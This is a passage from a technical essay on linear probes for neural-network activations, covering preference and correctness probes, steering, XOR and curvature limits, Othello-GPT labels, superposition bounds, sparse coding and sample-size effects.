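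The 2026 report also measured how well the text of a task predicts its utility without the model's activations. It trained a linear predictor on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a vector. On held-out topics this reached r = 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader objected that the encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too weak to be a fair baseline. Activations from Gemma before its chat training had reached 0.63, and an encoder with 8 billion parameters did almost as well.

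The result depends heavily on the baseline. With the small encoder as the floor and 94% of the variance as the ceiling, the probe recovers about two-thirds of the gap between them. With a floor of 0.63² ≈ 40%, it recovers about half. Gilg and colleagues used the larger encoder as their baseline, and their probes still beat it on both models, with a wider lead on held-out topics. Both the encoder and Gemma receive the whole task, so this lead reflects how easy the preferences are to read and doesn't prove that the encoder's vector lacks the information.

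When a test keeps the tasks fixed and changes the model's instructions, a probe's success is harder to explain by the wording of the tasks. In the 2026 report, instructions such as "You hate cheese" produced utilities that correlated at only 0.11 with the usual ones. The original probe, applied to activations recorded under those instructions, predicted the new utilities with r = 0.63. Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which said that the character liked or disliked a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task about that subject as the most affected of 50 tasks.

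The probe predicts less well when the model plays a very different character. Gilg and colleagues used prompts to give the model different characters, and found that a probe trained on one character predicted another's utilities with an average r of about 0.44. They also fine-tuned Qwen to behave sadistically. The probe trained on the original model then had a correlation of −0.10 with the fine-tuned model's preferences. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.71, so the preferences were still linearly readable. They tried only one fine-tuning recipe, and others may reduce the original probe's accuracy less.

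### From predicting choices to steering them

Steering tests whether the probe's direction can change choices. In the 2026 report, the researchers added the layer-31 direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. They used 300 pairs of tasks on which Gemma didn't always pick the same task. At the best strength, 3% of the activation's length, the probability of choosing a given task shifted by about 17 percentage points. Random directions had almost no effect.

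In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues steered the model at layer 23, which moved its probability of choosing the steered task from 0.01 at the most negative strength to 0.99 at the most positive.

The later experiment used a maximum strength of 6% and 150 new pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks. Some of the earlier pairs may have been hard to shift because the model always chose whichever task came first. The change of layer probably mattered most. The earlier experiment had used layer 31, but when the team compared layers at a single strength, steering worked well only from about layer 17 to layer 26.

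Another of their experiments suggests that editing the task tokens at layer 31 comes too late, because much of the choice has already moved from those tokens to the end of the prompt. They took the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, and pasted it into the original prompt. Pasting it at every layer flipped the stated choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Pasting it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onwards.

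The 0.99 figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. Steering barely worked on Qwen, although its probe was the more accurate of the two. The shift stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 even when the team varied the steering strength fortyfold. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and steering with a single direction is known to be weak on models with this design.

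Removing the direction from Gemma's activations also changed very little. The model made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, whereas removing a random direction left 75% to 96% of choices unchanged. Several directions predicted preferences on familiar topics, so the model may have been able to rely on the others. Removing one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to test whether the model depends on it.

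### Predicting a correct answer in advance

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the activation at the end of a question predicts if the model will answer correctly. The study trained difference-of-means probes on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On other TriviaQA questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. The ceiling is an AUROC of 1, because the models always wrote their most probable next token and so should give the same answer on a second run.

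The same probes also worked on some other subjects, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, they scored only 0.50 to 0.60.

The probes failed to transfer from trivia to mathematics. Each probe did reasonably well on the dataset it was trained on, but the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on mathematics using three Qwen models, the probes reached average AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.84 across three sets of problems.

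Even these probes did worse when the model reasoned for longer. The next table gives AUROCs for predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer over five attempts would be right. The word-count predictor gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
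| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

One likely reason is that the probe has to predict the result of a calculation the model hasn't started. Longer reasoning puts more steps, and more randomly chosen tokens, between the activation and the answer. The probe also has fewer failures to learn from. Randomness is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since an MLP still reached 0.76 at high effort.

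### How much the wording gives away

Much of the probe's success in the table could come from the wording of the questions. At low effort, word counts alone score 18 points above guessing, compared with 28 for the linear probe. At high effort, the figures are 8 and 14. On coding problems, word counts reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, while linear probes ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 depending on the model.

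Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a predictor trained on text-encoder vectors of the questions. On TriviaQA, this text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. When they applied both to questions about cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, the probe did better for every model. On GSM8K, the text predictor beat the probe for four of the six, but neither did much better than chance.

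The TriviaQA comparison is slightly biased against the activations. The text predictor used logistic regression, while the probe used the difference of means, which did much worse than logistic regression in Lee, Seo and Lim's hallucination experiments. The probe's advantage on new subjects is more informative, because it appeared despite this disadvantage.

None of these baselines measures how far a correctness probe's score would fall if the cues were removed from the questions. A probe and a text predictor can score equally well for different reasons, so the probe might still work without the cues. Measuring the drop would require questions that differ in difficulty but not in telltale wording. The preference study comes closer to such a test because it holds out whole topics, so the probe can't learn in training which of them the model likes. Gemma's correlation fell by only 0.03 on these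 topics.

### How much is already in the model's confidence

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may mainly be measuring the model's confidence. Cencerrado and colleagues found signs of this in some models. The questions these models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest probe scores, below those they answered incorrectly.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, measured confidence as the chance that two independently sampled answers agree. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this chance is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. They trained linear probes on 500 questions to predict it before the model answered. For four Qwen and Gemma models, the Spearman correlation was 0.68 to 0.75 on GSM8K and 0.38 to 0.68 on questions about social bias and safety. A linear probe can therefore predict fairly well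 how consistently a model will answer a mathematics problem, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

They then trained probes on activations recorded after a candidate answer, with correct answers always labelled as positive. Probes trained on pairs where the model gave the correct answer more probability chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability, while those trained on pairs where the model favoured the wrong answer did worse than the baseline on the same test questions. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the more probable one, still tended to select correct answers. A probe trained with "correct" and "incorrect" labels can therefore measure how much probability the model gives an answer.

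Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, estimated how much of a probe's signal is already in the model's output confidence. The probe's target was the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a linear probe's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.549 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.282 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. Controlling for how widely the model spread its probability over all tokens reduced it to 0.196.

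Across 13 models, the top probability and vector length together accounted for an average of 57.7% of the correlation. Loss on ordinary text depends directly on the probabilities that define confidence, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for correctness probes. But it shows that researchers need to compare a probe with the model's output probabilities before concluding that it finds information those probabilities don't contain.

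The signal that remained after the controls was between 0.21 and 0.38 for six configurations of Pythia, a family of research models, but only about 0.10 for models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Where the signal survived, it had some practical value. Carmichael applied probes trained on ordinary text to question-answering tasks and used them to flag 20% of the answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probes caught errors that a confidence check missed, and these made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

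## Why can information be present that a linear probe cannot read?

Gemma's preference probe left about a fifth of the repeatable variance unexplained, although the activation it read almost certainly identifies the task. One possible reason is an approximation gap, which more training data cannot close. This gap can arise when the target depends on a combination of coordinates, when the activations lie on a curve, or when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Sometimes the cause is the researcher's choice of label.

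### Targets that depend on a combination

Take four equally likely activations with two coordinates each, and let the target be the product of the coordinates, y = x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Knowing only one coordinate does not help predict the target. When x₁ is 1, the target is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the same holds when x₁ is −1. The covariance between each coordinate and the target is therefore zero. Since the coordinates are also uncorrelated with each other, least squares sets both weights to zero, so the best linear prediction is the mean and R² is 0. If the researcher adds the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the probe gives it a weight of 1 and R² rises to 1. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or") because the target depends on whether exactly one of the two inputs is positive.

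The AUROC is also no better than guessing. Apart from the constant, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) get opposite scores whatever the weights, and so do (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores of both classes are therefore symmetric around the same point, and the probe ranks exactly half of the positive-negative pairs correctly. But a linear classifier that predicts yes only for (1, 1) gets three of the four cases right, so accuracy can be 75% on balanced classes even when the best linear R² is 0.

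Something similar could happen with language. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the adjective in a film review is favourable, another encodes whether "not" comes before it, and the sentiment of the phrase is their product. A linear probe for sentiment would fail at a layer that encodes the two facts separately and succeed at a later layer that has combined them. The failure also depends on an exact symmetry. If the activation for "not good" contains even a small component beyond the sum of a "not" part and a "good" part, the four points no longer lie in a plane, and a linear probe can separate them in any way. But when that component is small, the probe needs large weights to use it, which makes it sensitive to noise.

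A puzzle for students of interpretability contains a trained network with a related code. The network labels short texts for eight features, such as whether they contain a question or mention food, and gets each feature right more than 95% of the time. In a hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes read seven of the features with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe scored 0.487 and an MLP scored 0.987.

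The country feature shares a direction with the food feature. A text's position along this direction is positive if it mentions food and negative if it doesn't. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, and texts that mention no country lie far from zero on either side. Texts with and without a country therefore have about the same average position, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart. The square of the position separates them with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and country occurred almost independently in the 1,500 test texts, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

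A network can also be trained to produce such codes. In a follow-up experiment, the network was trained to keep recognising countries while preventing a linear classifier from reading them in two of its coordinates. The linear classifier ended with an AUROC of 0.52, and an MLP with 0.97. The country texts had formed two separate clumps with the other texts in between. These examples show that a network can retain a feature that linear probes cannot read, but they come from small networks and don't measure how often this happens in ordinary language models.

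### Othello and the choice of label

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello to find out whether it tracks the board. Black and white take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The lists contained only the moves, so a disc's current colour has to be worked out from every flip since it was placed.

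*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes two-layer MLP probes, one trained for each tile to classify it as black, white or blank. These probes did better than linear ones, which seemed to show that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes then worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested such probes at eight successive layers and found that their accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first to 99.5% at the sixth, and stayed there.

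A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour because the colour is the XOR of two other features. For an occupied tile, let r be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then c = r·t, where 1 means black. If the activations store r and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read both, but it cannot read their product. Fitting one linear probe to the positions where black is to move and another to the rest solves this, because c equals r in the first group and −r in the second.

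The relative labels also suit the task better. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. The rule is the same for both colours, so a model trained to predict legal moves gains little from representing discs as black or white.

Garg computed floors for both sets of labels, using features that record who placed each disc but ignore all flips. For black, white and empty, the floor was an accuracy of 0.80, and the linear probe reached only 0.74. A nonlinear probe reached about 0.89, recovering 45% of the headroom. For mine, theirs and empty, the floor was 0.81, but the linear probe reached 0.99, recovering 92% of the headroom. Since the two floors are almost the same, an easier target doesn't explain the linear probe's success with the relative labels.

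The probe that scored 0.74 may have read almost no information about colour. Garg gives the chance level as 0.46. If that is the share of empty tiles, a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

Both teams also tested whether the board representation affects the model's moves. Li's team altered the activations until their nonlinear probes decoded a different board, then let the remaining layers run. In some situations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues accurately controlled the model just by adding and subtracting vectors, for instance to turn one of the player's discs into an opponent's. An intervention guided by a nonlinear probe can therefore work even when the underlying code is linear, so the success of Li's intervention wasn't evidence that the code is nonlinear.

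### Activations on a curve

A linear probe measures displacement in a straight line, which can differ greatly from distance along a curved surface. Hai and Li (2026) worked out the consequences for a sphere in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*

A sphere of curvature κ has radius 1/√κ. Suppose the centres of two classes are a distance r apart, measured along the surface. Lines from the centre of the sphere to these two points meet at an angle of r divided by the radius, or √κ·r. The straight line between the points, called the chord, completes a triangle whose other two sides are radii. Cutting this triangle down the middle gives two right-angled triangles, each with a longest side of 1/√κ and an angle of √κ·r/2 at the centre of the sphere. Half the chord is therefore (1/√κ)·sin(√κ·r/2), and

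chord = (2/√κ)·sin(√κ·r/2).

Nearby points on the sphere are about as far apart in a straight line as along the surface, but the chord can never exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ. With κ = 1, surface distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 give chords of 0.49, 0.96, 1.68 and 1.99. The probe's scores at the two class centres differ by at most the length of its weight vector times the chord, so moving the classes further apart along the surface eventually stops helping.

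If the scores within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best linear AUROC is about Φ(chord/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, two classes 3 apart on a flat surface would give an AUROC of 0.98. The same distance along a sphere with κ = 1 gives 0.92, which is the highest AUROC possible for any two classes on that sphere.

A nonlinear probe may not recover the difference. If each class is a cloud around one point and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the best boundary between two classes is flat, so a linear probe is already optimal. Hai and Li confirmed in simulations that kernel methods and MLPs recover almost none of the difference in that case.

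Curvature matters more when the target is the position along the curve. For example, activations might be spread evenly around a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, while the target is the angle θ, from −π to π. The best linear fit is 2 sin θ, which explains 6/π² ≈ 61% of the variance. A decoder that converts the two coordinates back into an angle explains all of it. A linear R² of 0.6 can therefore come from activations that encode the angle exactly. Milder bending lowers R² far less, and on a half-circle the best linear R² is 0.99.

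Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days were evenly spaced and numbered 0 to 6 from Monday to Sunday, a linear probe for the number would reach an R² of only 0.66 even without noise, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but at the other end of the scale.

As with Othello, a linear probe's success depends largely on the target. A linear probe could read the sine and cosine of the day's angle perfectly. A linear classifier could also pick out any single day, or the weekend, because a straight line can separate neighbouring points from the rest of a circle. It could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

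### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but text can express far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. This can work because only a few features are active in any one text.

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Each feature has a value between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 0.4, the activation is (0.4, 0). If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 0.6, it is (0.3, 0.52). A probe that uses the first coordinate to measure feature 1 gives the first case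 a higher score, although feature 1 is stronger in the second.

Other weights do not solve the problem. If two random features are active each time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe for feature 1 reaches an R² of 5/6, or 0.83. A nonlinear decoder can reach 1. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the wedge that contains the activation (x, y) reveals which two features are active. Two equations then give their two values. For feature 1, the whole procedure reduces to

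z₁ = max(0, x + |y|/√3).

This formula bends at the edges of the wedges, which a weighted sum cannot do.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this distinction to split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. (This is Nikhil Garg; the floors and ceilings are from Pranjal Garg.) Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that, for every feature, some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers the feature's value to within a small error ε. The three features above are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

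The direction that reads a feature can also differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) then read "cat" perfectly, because they give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", even though they point 45° away from the direction that stores "cat". A probe's weights need to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features.

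### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If any decoder is allowed, earlier results in compressed sensing show that a multiple of k·log(m/k) is enough. For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues proved that d must be at least a multiple of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that a multiple of k²·log m is enough. The number of dimensions needed for linear decoding therefore grows roughly with k² rather than k.

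The square comes from interference. When a probe reads one feature, every other active feature adds an error equal to its value times the overlap between its direction and the probe's weights. In the worst case, k such errors all have the same sign, so each overlap has to be smaller than ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log m / d), so keeping them below ε/k requires d to exceed about k²·log m / ε². The harder part of the proof shows that no other arrangement of directions can do much better than a random one. Adding a threshold or an increasing activation function, as logistic regression does, doesn't help either.

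*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. The 920 and 20,000 figures are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which is still below 4,096.

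Linear probes need not fail in a model of this size. The bounds require every feature to be accurate for every permitted combination, while a probe's score is an average. For example, suppose that features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and that 100 are active, each with a value of 1. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about √100/64 ≈ 0.16 to the reading of a feature that is either 0 or 1. On a test set with equal numbers of each value, the AUROC would be almost 1 and R² about 0.91. Superposition of unrelated features is therefore a weak explanation for an R² of 0.6 on such a test set. Features that often occur together and have strongly overlapping directions could lower the score more.

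### Recovering what a weighted sum misses

Sparse coding is a way of reading superposed features that takes advantage of how few are active. It starts from a dictionary W, a table whose columns are the feature directions. For each activation x, it searches for the feature values h that minimise

½‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the chosen features reproduce the activation. The second sums the absolute values in h, which penalises explanations that use many features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues minimised this objective with an algorithm called FISTA, which repeatedly adjusts all the values to reduce the error and sets small ones to zero. The resulting map from activation to h is nonlinear because the set of active features differs from one activation to the next, as with the wedges in the three-feature example.

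A sparse autoencoder is a faster alternative. It learns a dictionary together with an encoder, which turns an activation into feature values in a single pass. The encoder usually computes weighted sums and then applies a cut-off.

The team compared these methods on simulated activations, where they knew the true features. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

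With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. When it also had to learn the dictionary from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more features, it could no longer learn a good dictionary and did worse than the probe.

The linear probe's shortfall comes partly from its training data, not only from an approximation gap. In that data, certain other features always accompanied feature 1, so the probe could partly rely on them, and the test removed those cues. A linear probe trained on all combinations of features might have done better.

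The team also varied the number of training examples from 100 to 100,000, using 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. For FISTA with a learned dictionary, more data removed nearly all of the shortfall, as the average correlation between recovered and true features rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 despite the extra data, and a third fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

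One reason is that the encoder computes all the features in a single pass. If two directions overlap, finding that one feature is active should weaken the evidence for the other, but a single pass has no step for making this correction, and more examples can't add one. The learned dictionary can also be wrong, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which problem matters more. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, they blame the encoder and report that FISTA helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the full text of an updated version, they blame the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder makes little difference.

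The answer may depend on the number of features. With 100 features, one type of autoencoder learned a dictionary of directions very close to the true ones, and FISTA used it to recover the features well, with a correlation of 0.87. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match), and no inference method can make up for a dictionary that poor.

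On real language models, sparse coding was only slightly more accurate than linear probes. Across eight text-classification datasets, its average accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it reached 92.4%, and the other two reached 92.2%. Superposition therefore seems to reduce linear probes' accuracy very little on these tasks, as far as this method can detect. However, the datasets don't hold out any combinations of features, so they don't test the case where probes did worst in simulation.

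### When the information is missing

A nonlinear decoder does not help if the activations for different target values are practically the same. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely example. It introduces TC-Bench, a collection of satellite images of tropical cyclones, and uses linear probes to test whether the activations of vision models track physical quantities such as the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

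The models did well when probes were trained on data from all but one weather agency and tested on the remaining one, a common test of generalisation. They did badly on intense storms, with central pressures below 980 hectopascals. Storms at 905 and 915 hectopascals can have almost identical eyes and clouds, and the models produce similar activations for them. In other cases, the predicted pressure changed by more than 30 hectopascals as the clouds visibly spread, although the actual pressure stayed the same.

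If two storms with different pressures produce activations as similar as those of two storms with the same pressure, no decoder can reliably tell them apart. Yao and colleagues show that a linear probe fails. They don't claim that a nonlinear probe would fail too, but the look-alike images are a reason to expect little from a stronger decoder. Training a network directly on the images could help show where the information is lost. If that network also failed, the images would probably lack the information. If it succeeded, the vision model would have either lost the information or encoded it in a form the linear probe can't read.

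Missing information can also put an exact limit on a score. Suppose a probe has to tell which of two demographic groups a text is about, but only 30% of the texts in each group contain any clue. If the clues are perfectly readable and texts without a clue score between the two groups' texts with clues, the probe correctly orders any pair with one text from each group as long as at least one text has a clue. In the other 0.7² = 49% of pairs, neither text has a clue, and the order is right only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.49/2, or about 0.76. Hai and Li proved that, under their model, this limit also applies to nonlinear probes. An auditor who saw a linear probe score 0.75 on such texts would gain almost nothing by switching to an MLP.

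### Why linear reading usually works

Despite these limitations, linear probes recover a wide range of features from language models. One explanation is that the model, like a linear probe, extracts much of its information through weighted sums. Attention passes on weighted sums of the coordinates at other positions, each feed-forward neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the unembedding uses one to score each possible next token. A neuron can therefore pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step, while a nonlinearly encoded feature would take more computation.

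This argument is almost conclusive at the last layer. The log-odds of one next token over another are a weighted sum of the coordinates of the length-normalised final activation, so a linear probe with the right weights can reproduce any choice that appears in the model's next token. The argument is much weaker at a middle layer, where the model may not have computed that choice yet.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to every feature that a later component reads linearly. Suppose the component computes w·h from the activation h. Two texts with the same value of the feature must then give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about the feature therefore lies along w in every context.

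This proof covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, so it cannot show that all the features a model uses are of this kind. Feed-forward networks can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, so they could use an XOR code. The theorem does establish that if one fixed component reads a feature linearly, that feature has the same direction in all contexts, which helps explain why a single probe can work on very different texts.

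To study the role of linear reading, Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They replaced the usual linear unembedding step with an MLP. The MLP got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. So without a linear output step, the model sometimes learned a linearly readable code, but it often learned a different one that worked just as well.

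Another test used the word for a concept as a ready-made probe direction. If "France" has a fixed direction, the activation for the word itself should point the same way as the activations for indirect descriptions of the country. The team compared these activations in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B. For countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions, the word's activation was more similar to those for descriptions of its own concept than to those for descriptions of other concepts in 86% to 98% of heads. This supports shared directions, but the comparison used averages over many descriptions, so it doesn't show how accurately a linear probe would classify individual descriptions.

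Even if each component reads linearly, it reads only a limited number of features. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with a few thousand neurons computes only a few thousand weighted sums, far fewer than the number of features the previous layer could store. A feature therefore needs to be linearly readable mainly when the next steps of the computation use it directly. An Othello model doesn't use a disc's colour this way, because it can find every legal move from which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The same may be true of many labels that researchers choose, such as whether a model's answer will be correct.

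## How many training examples does a probe need?

The number needed depends on the decoder, how many directions the activations vary in, and the purpose of the experiment. A few hundred examples can be enough to show that a probe beats chance but far too few to reach the best score its decoder family allows.

### Four reasons for a low score

When a probe scores below the input ceiling, the shortfall has up to four parts:

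- Missing information is the difference between the input ceiling and the best score that any decoder could reach from the activations the probe receives.
- The approximation gap is what more training data cannot close.
- The estimation gap is the loss from a finite training set, even if the fitting procedure works perfectly.
- Failed optimisation is a further loss that occurs when the procedure doesn't find the weights it was looking for.

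Up to now, "estimation gap" has included failed optimisation. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two, which have different remedies. More examples shrink the estimation gap, while an MLP whose training has stalled may only need a new random start or another learning rate. The training score helps to tell them apart, because a stalled MLP does badly even on its training examples, while one with a large estimation gap does well on those and badly on new ones.

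A similar comparison can separate the estimation gap from the first two parts. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) applied it to linear probes on 169 vision models trained on images without labels. The paper used a probe's error on its own training images to approximate its error with unlimited data, and the increase in error on images held out from the probe to approximate the estimation gap. In early models, most of the error came from representations that a linear probe could not use well. In the best recent models, the largest source of error was the probe's finite training set, even though the dataset, ImageNet, has over a million training images.

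The number of labels changed which of two models, SwAV and MSN, looked better. With all the labels, a linear probe was 76% accurate on SwAV and 74% on MSN. With three labelled images per category, it was 37% accurate on SwAV and 63% on MSN.

Dubois and colleagues' method needs a large training set because a linear probe's training score is almost meaningless when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

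### How an MLP can lose at 300 examples and win at 30,000

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out score against the number of training examples, n. The following curves extend the earlier imaginary example, in which a perfect decoder reaches an R² of 0.80, the best linear probe 0.65 and the best MLP 0.75. Suppose the estimation gap is 1.5/√n for the linear probe and 6/√n for the MLP, which has more weights to learn.

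| Training examples | Linear R² | MLP R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 30,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The MLP probe does 0.16 worse than the linear probe with 300 training examples and 0.07 better with 30,000. The two perform equally at about 2,000 examples, where the MLP's disadvantage in estimation gap equals its advantage in approximation gap.

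With only 900 examples, the MLP probe scores lower than the linear probe, but a researcher could get a hint of how more data would affect them by training both on random subsets. Going from 300 to 900 examples raises the linear probe's score by 0.04 and the MLP's by 0.15, so the linear probe is close to its limit while the MLP is still improving quickly. Extrapolating beyond 900 examples is risky because real curves may not follow a simple formula, but these gains are more informative about the effect of more data than the two scores at 900.

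### Examples per dimension

For a linear probe fitted by ordinary least squares, theory gives the cost of a small sample exactly in a simple case. Suppose that the activations have d coordinates and follow a multidimensional bell curve, and that the best linear probe's errors have variance σ² and are independent of the activations. Fitting the weights on n examples then adds an average squared error of

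σ² · d / (n − d − 1)

whenever n is greater than d + 1. What matters is therefore mostly the ratio n/d, the number of examples per coordinate.

If the best possible R² is 0.65, σ² is 35% of the target's variance. With 4,096 coordinates, ten training examples per coordinate (about 41,000 in all) give an expected R² of 0.61. Five per coordinate give 0.56, and two give 0.30. At 1.1 per coordinate, the expected R² is −2.9, far worse than the 0 from always predicting the mean. When n is below d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which is right.

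Yet Gilg and colleagues' ridge probe predicted Gemma's preferences with a correlation of about 0.87 after training on 4,000 tasks, fewer than one for each of the 5,376 coordinates. This is possible because ridge regression does not treat all directions alike. Let S be the sum of the squared training activations along one of the directions in which they vary independently. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight for that direction by

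S / (S + α),

where α is the strength of the penalty. Directions in which the activations vary a lot keep most of their weight, and those in which they hardly vary lose nearly all of it.

If S is 10,000 along 50 directions and 10 along the other 4,046, then with α = 1,000 each of the 50 keeps 91% of its weight and each of the others keeps 1%. These fractions add up to about 86, the effective number of parameters, so the probe needs roughly as much data as one with 86 coordinates. But ridge nearly erases any feature stored in one of the 4,046 directions where S is small, so the penalty needs tuning on validation data.

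Linear discriminant analysis has a similar problem, because it has to invert the covariance matrix. For 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. In a small sample, some directions seem to have almost no variance purely by chance, and inverting the matrix gives them enormous weights. Covariance shrinkage replaces the estimated matrix with a blend,

(1 − λ) · estimated covariance + λ · v · identity matrix,

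where v is the average variance. If v is 1 and λ is 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of 0.001 gets a variance of about 0.1 instead. Its multiplier in the inverse falls from 1,000 to about 10.

Hai and Li, who used probes to detect social bias, show how badly estimates of class separation can be wrong when n/d is small. They simulated two classes with identical distributions, using 300 examples and 768 coordinates. The true separation was 0 standard deviations, but the ordinary estimate was 3.24, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. Chance alone explains an estimate this large. If each class has 150 examples and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the difference between the class averages has a variance of 2/150 in each coordinate. Over 768 coordinates this adds up to about 10.2, whose square root is 3.2.

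Their remedy combines a shrunken covariance with cross-fitting. They split the data in two, estimated the difference between the classes in each half, and multiplied the two estimates. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, they mostly cancel instead of being squared. The estimated separation fell to 0.50.

### The square-root law and its limits

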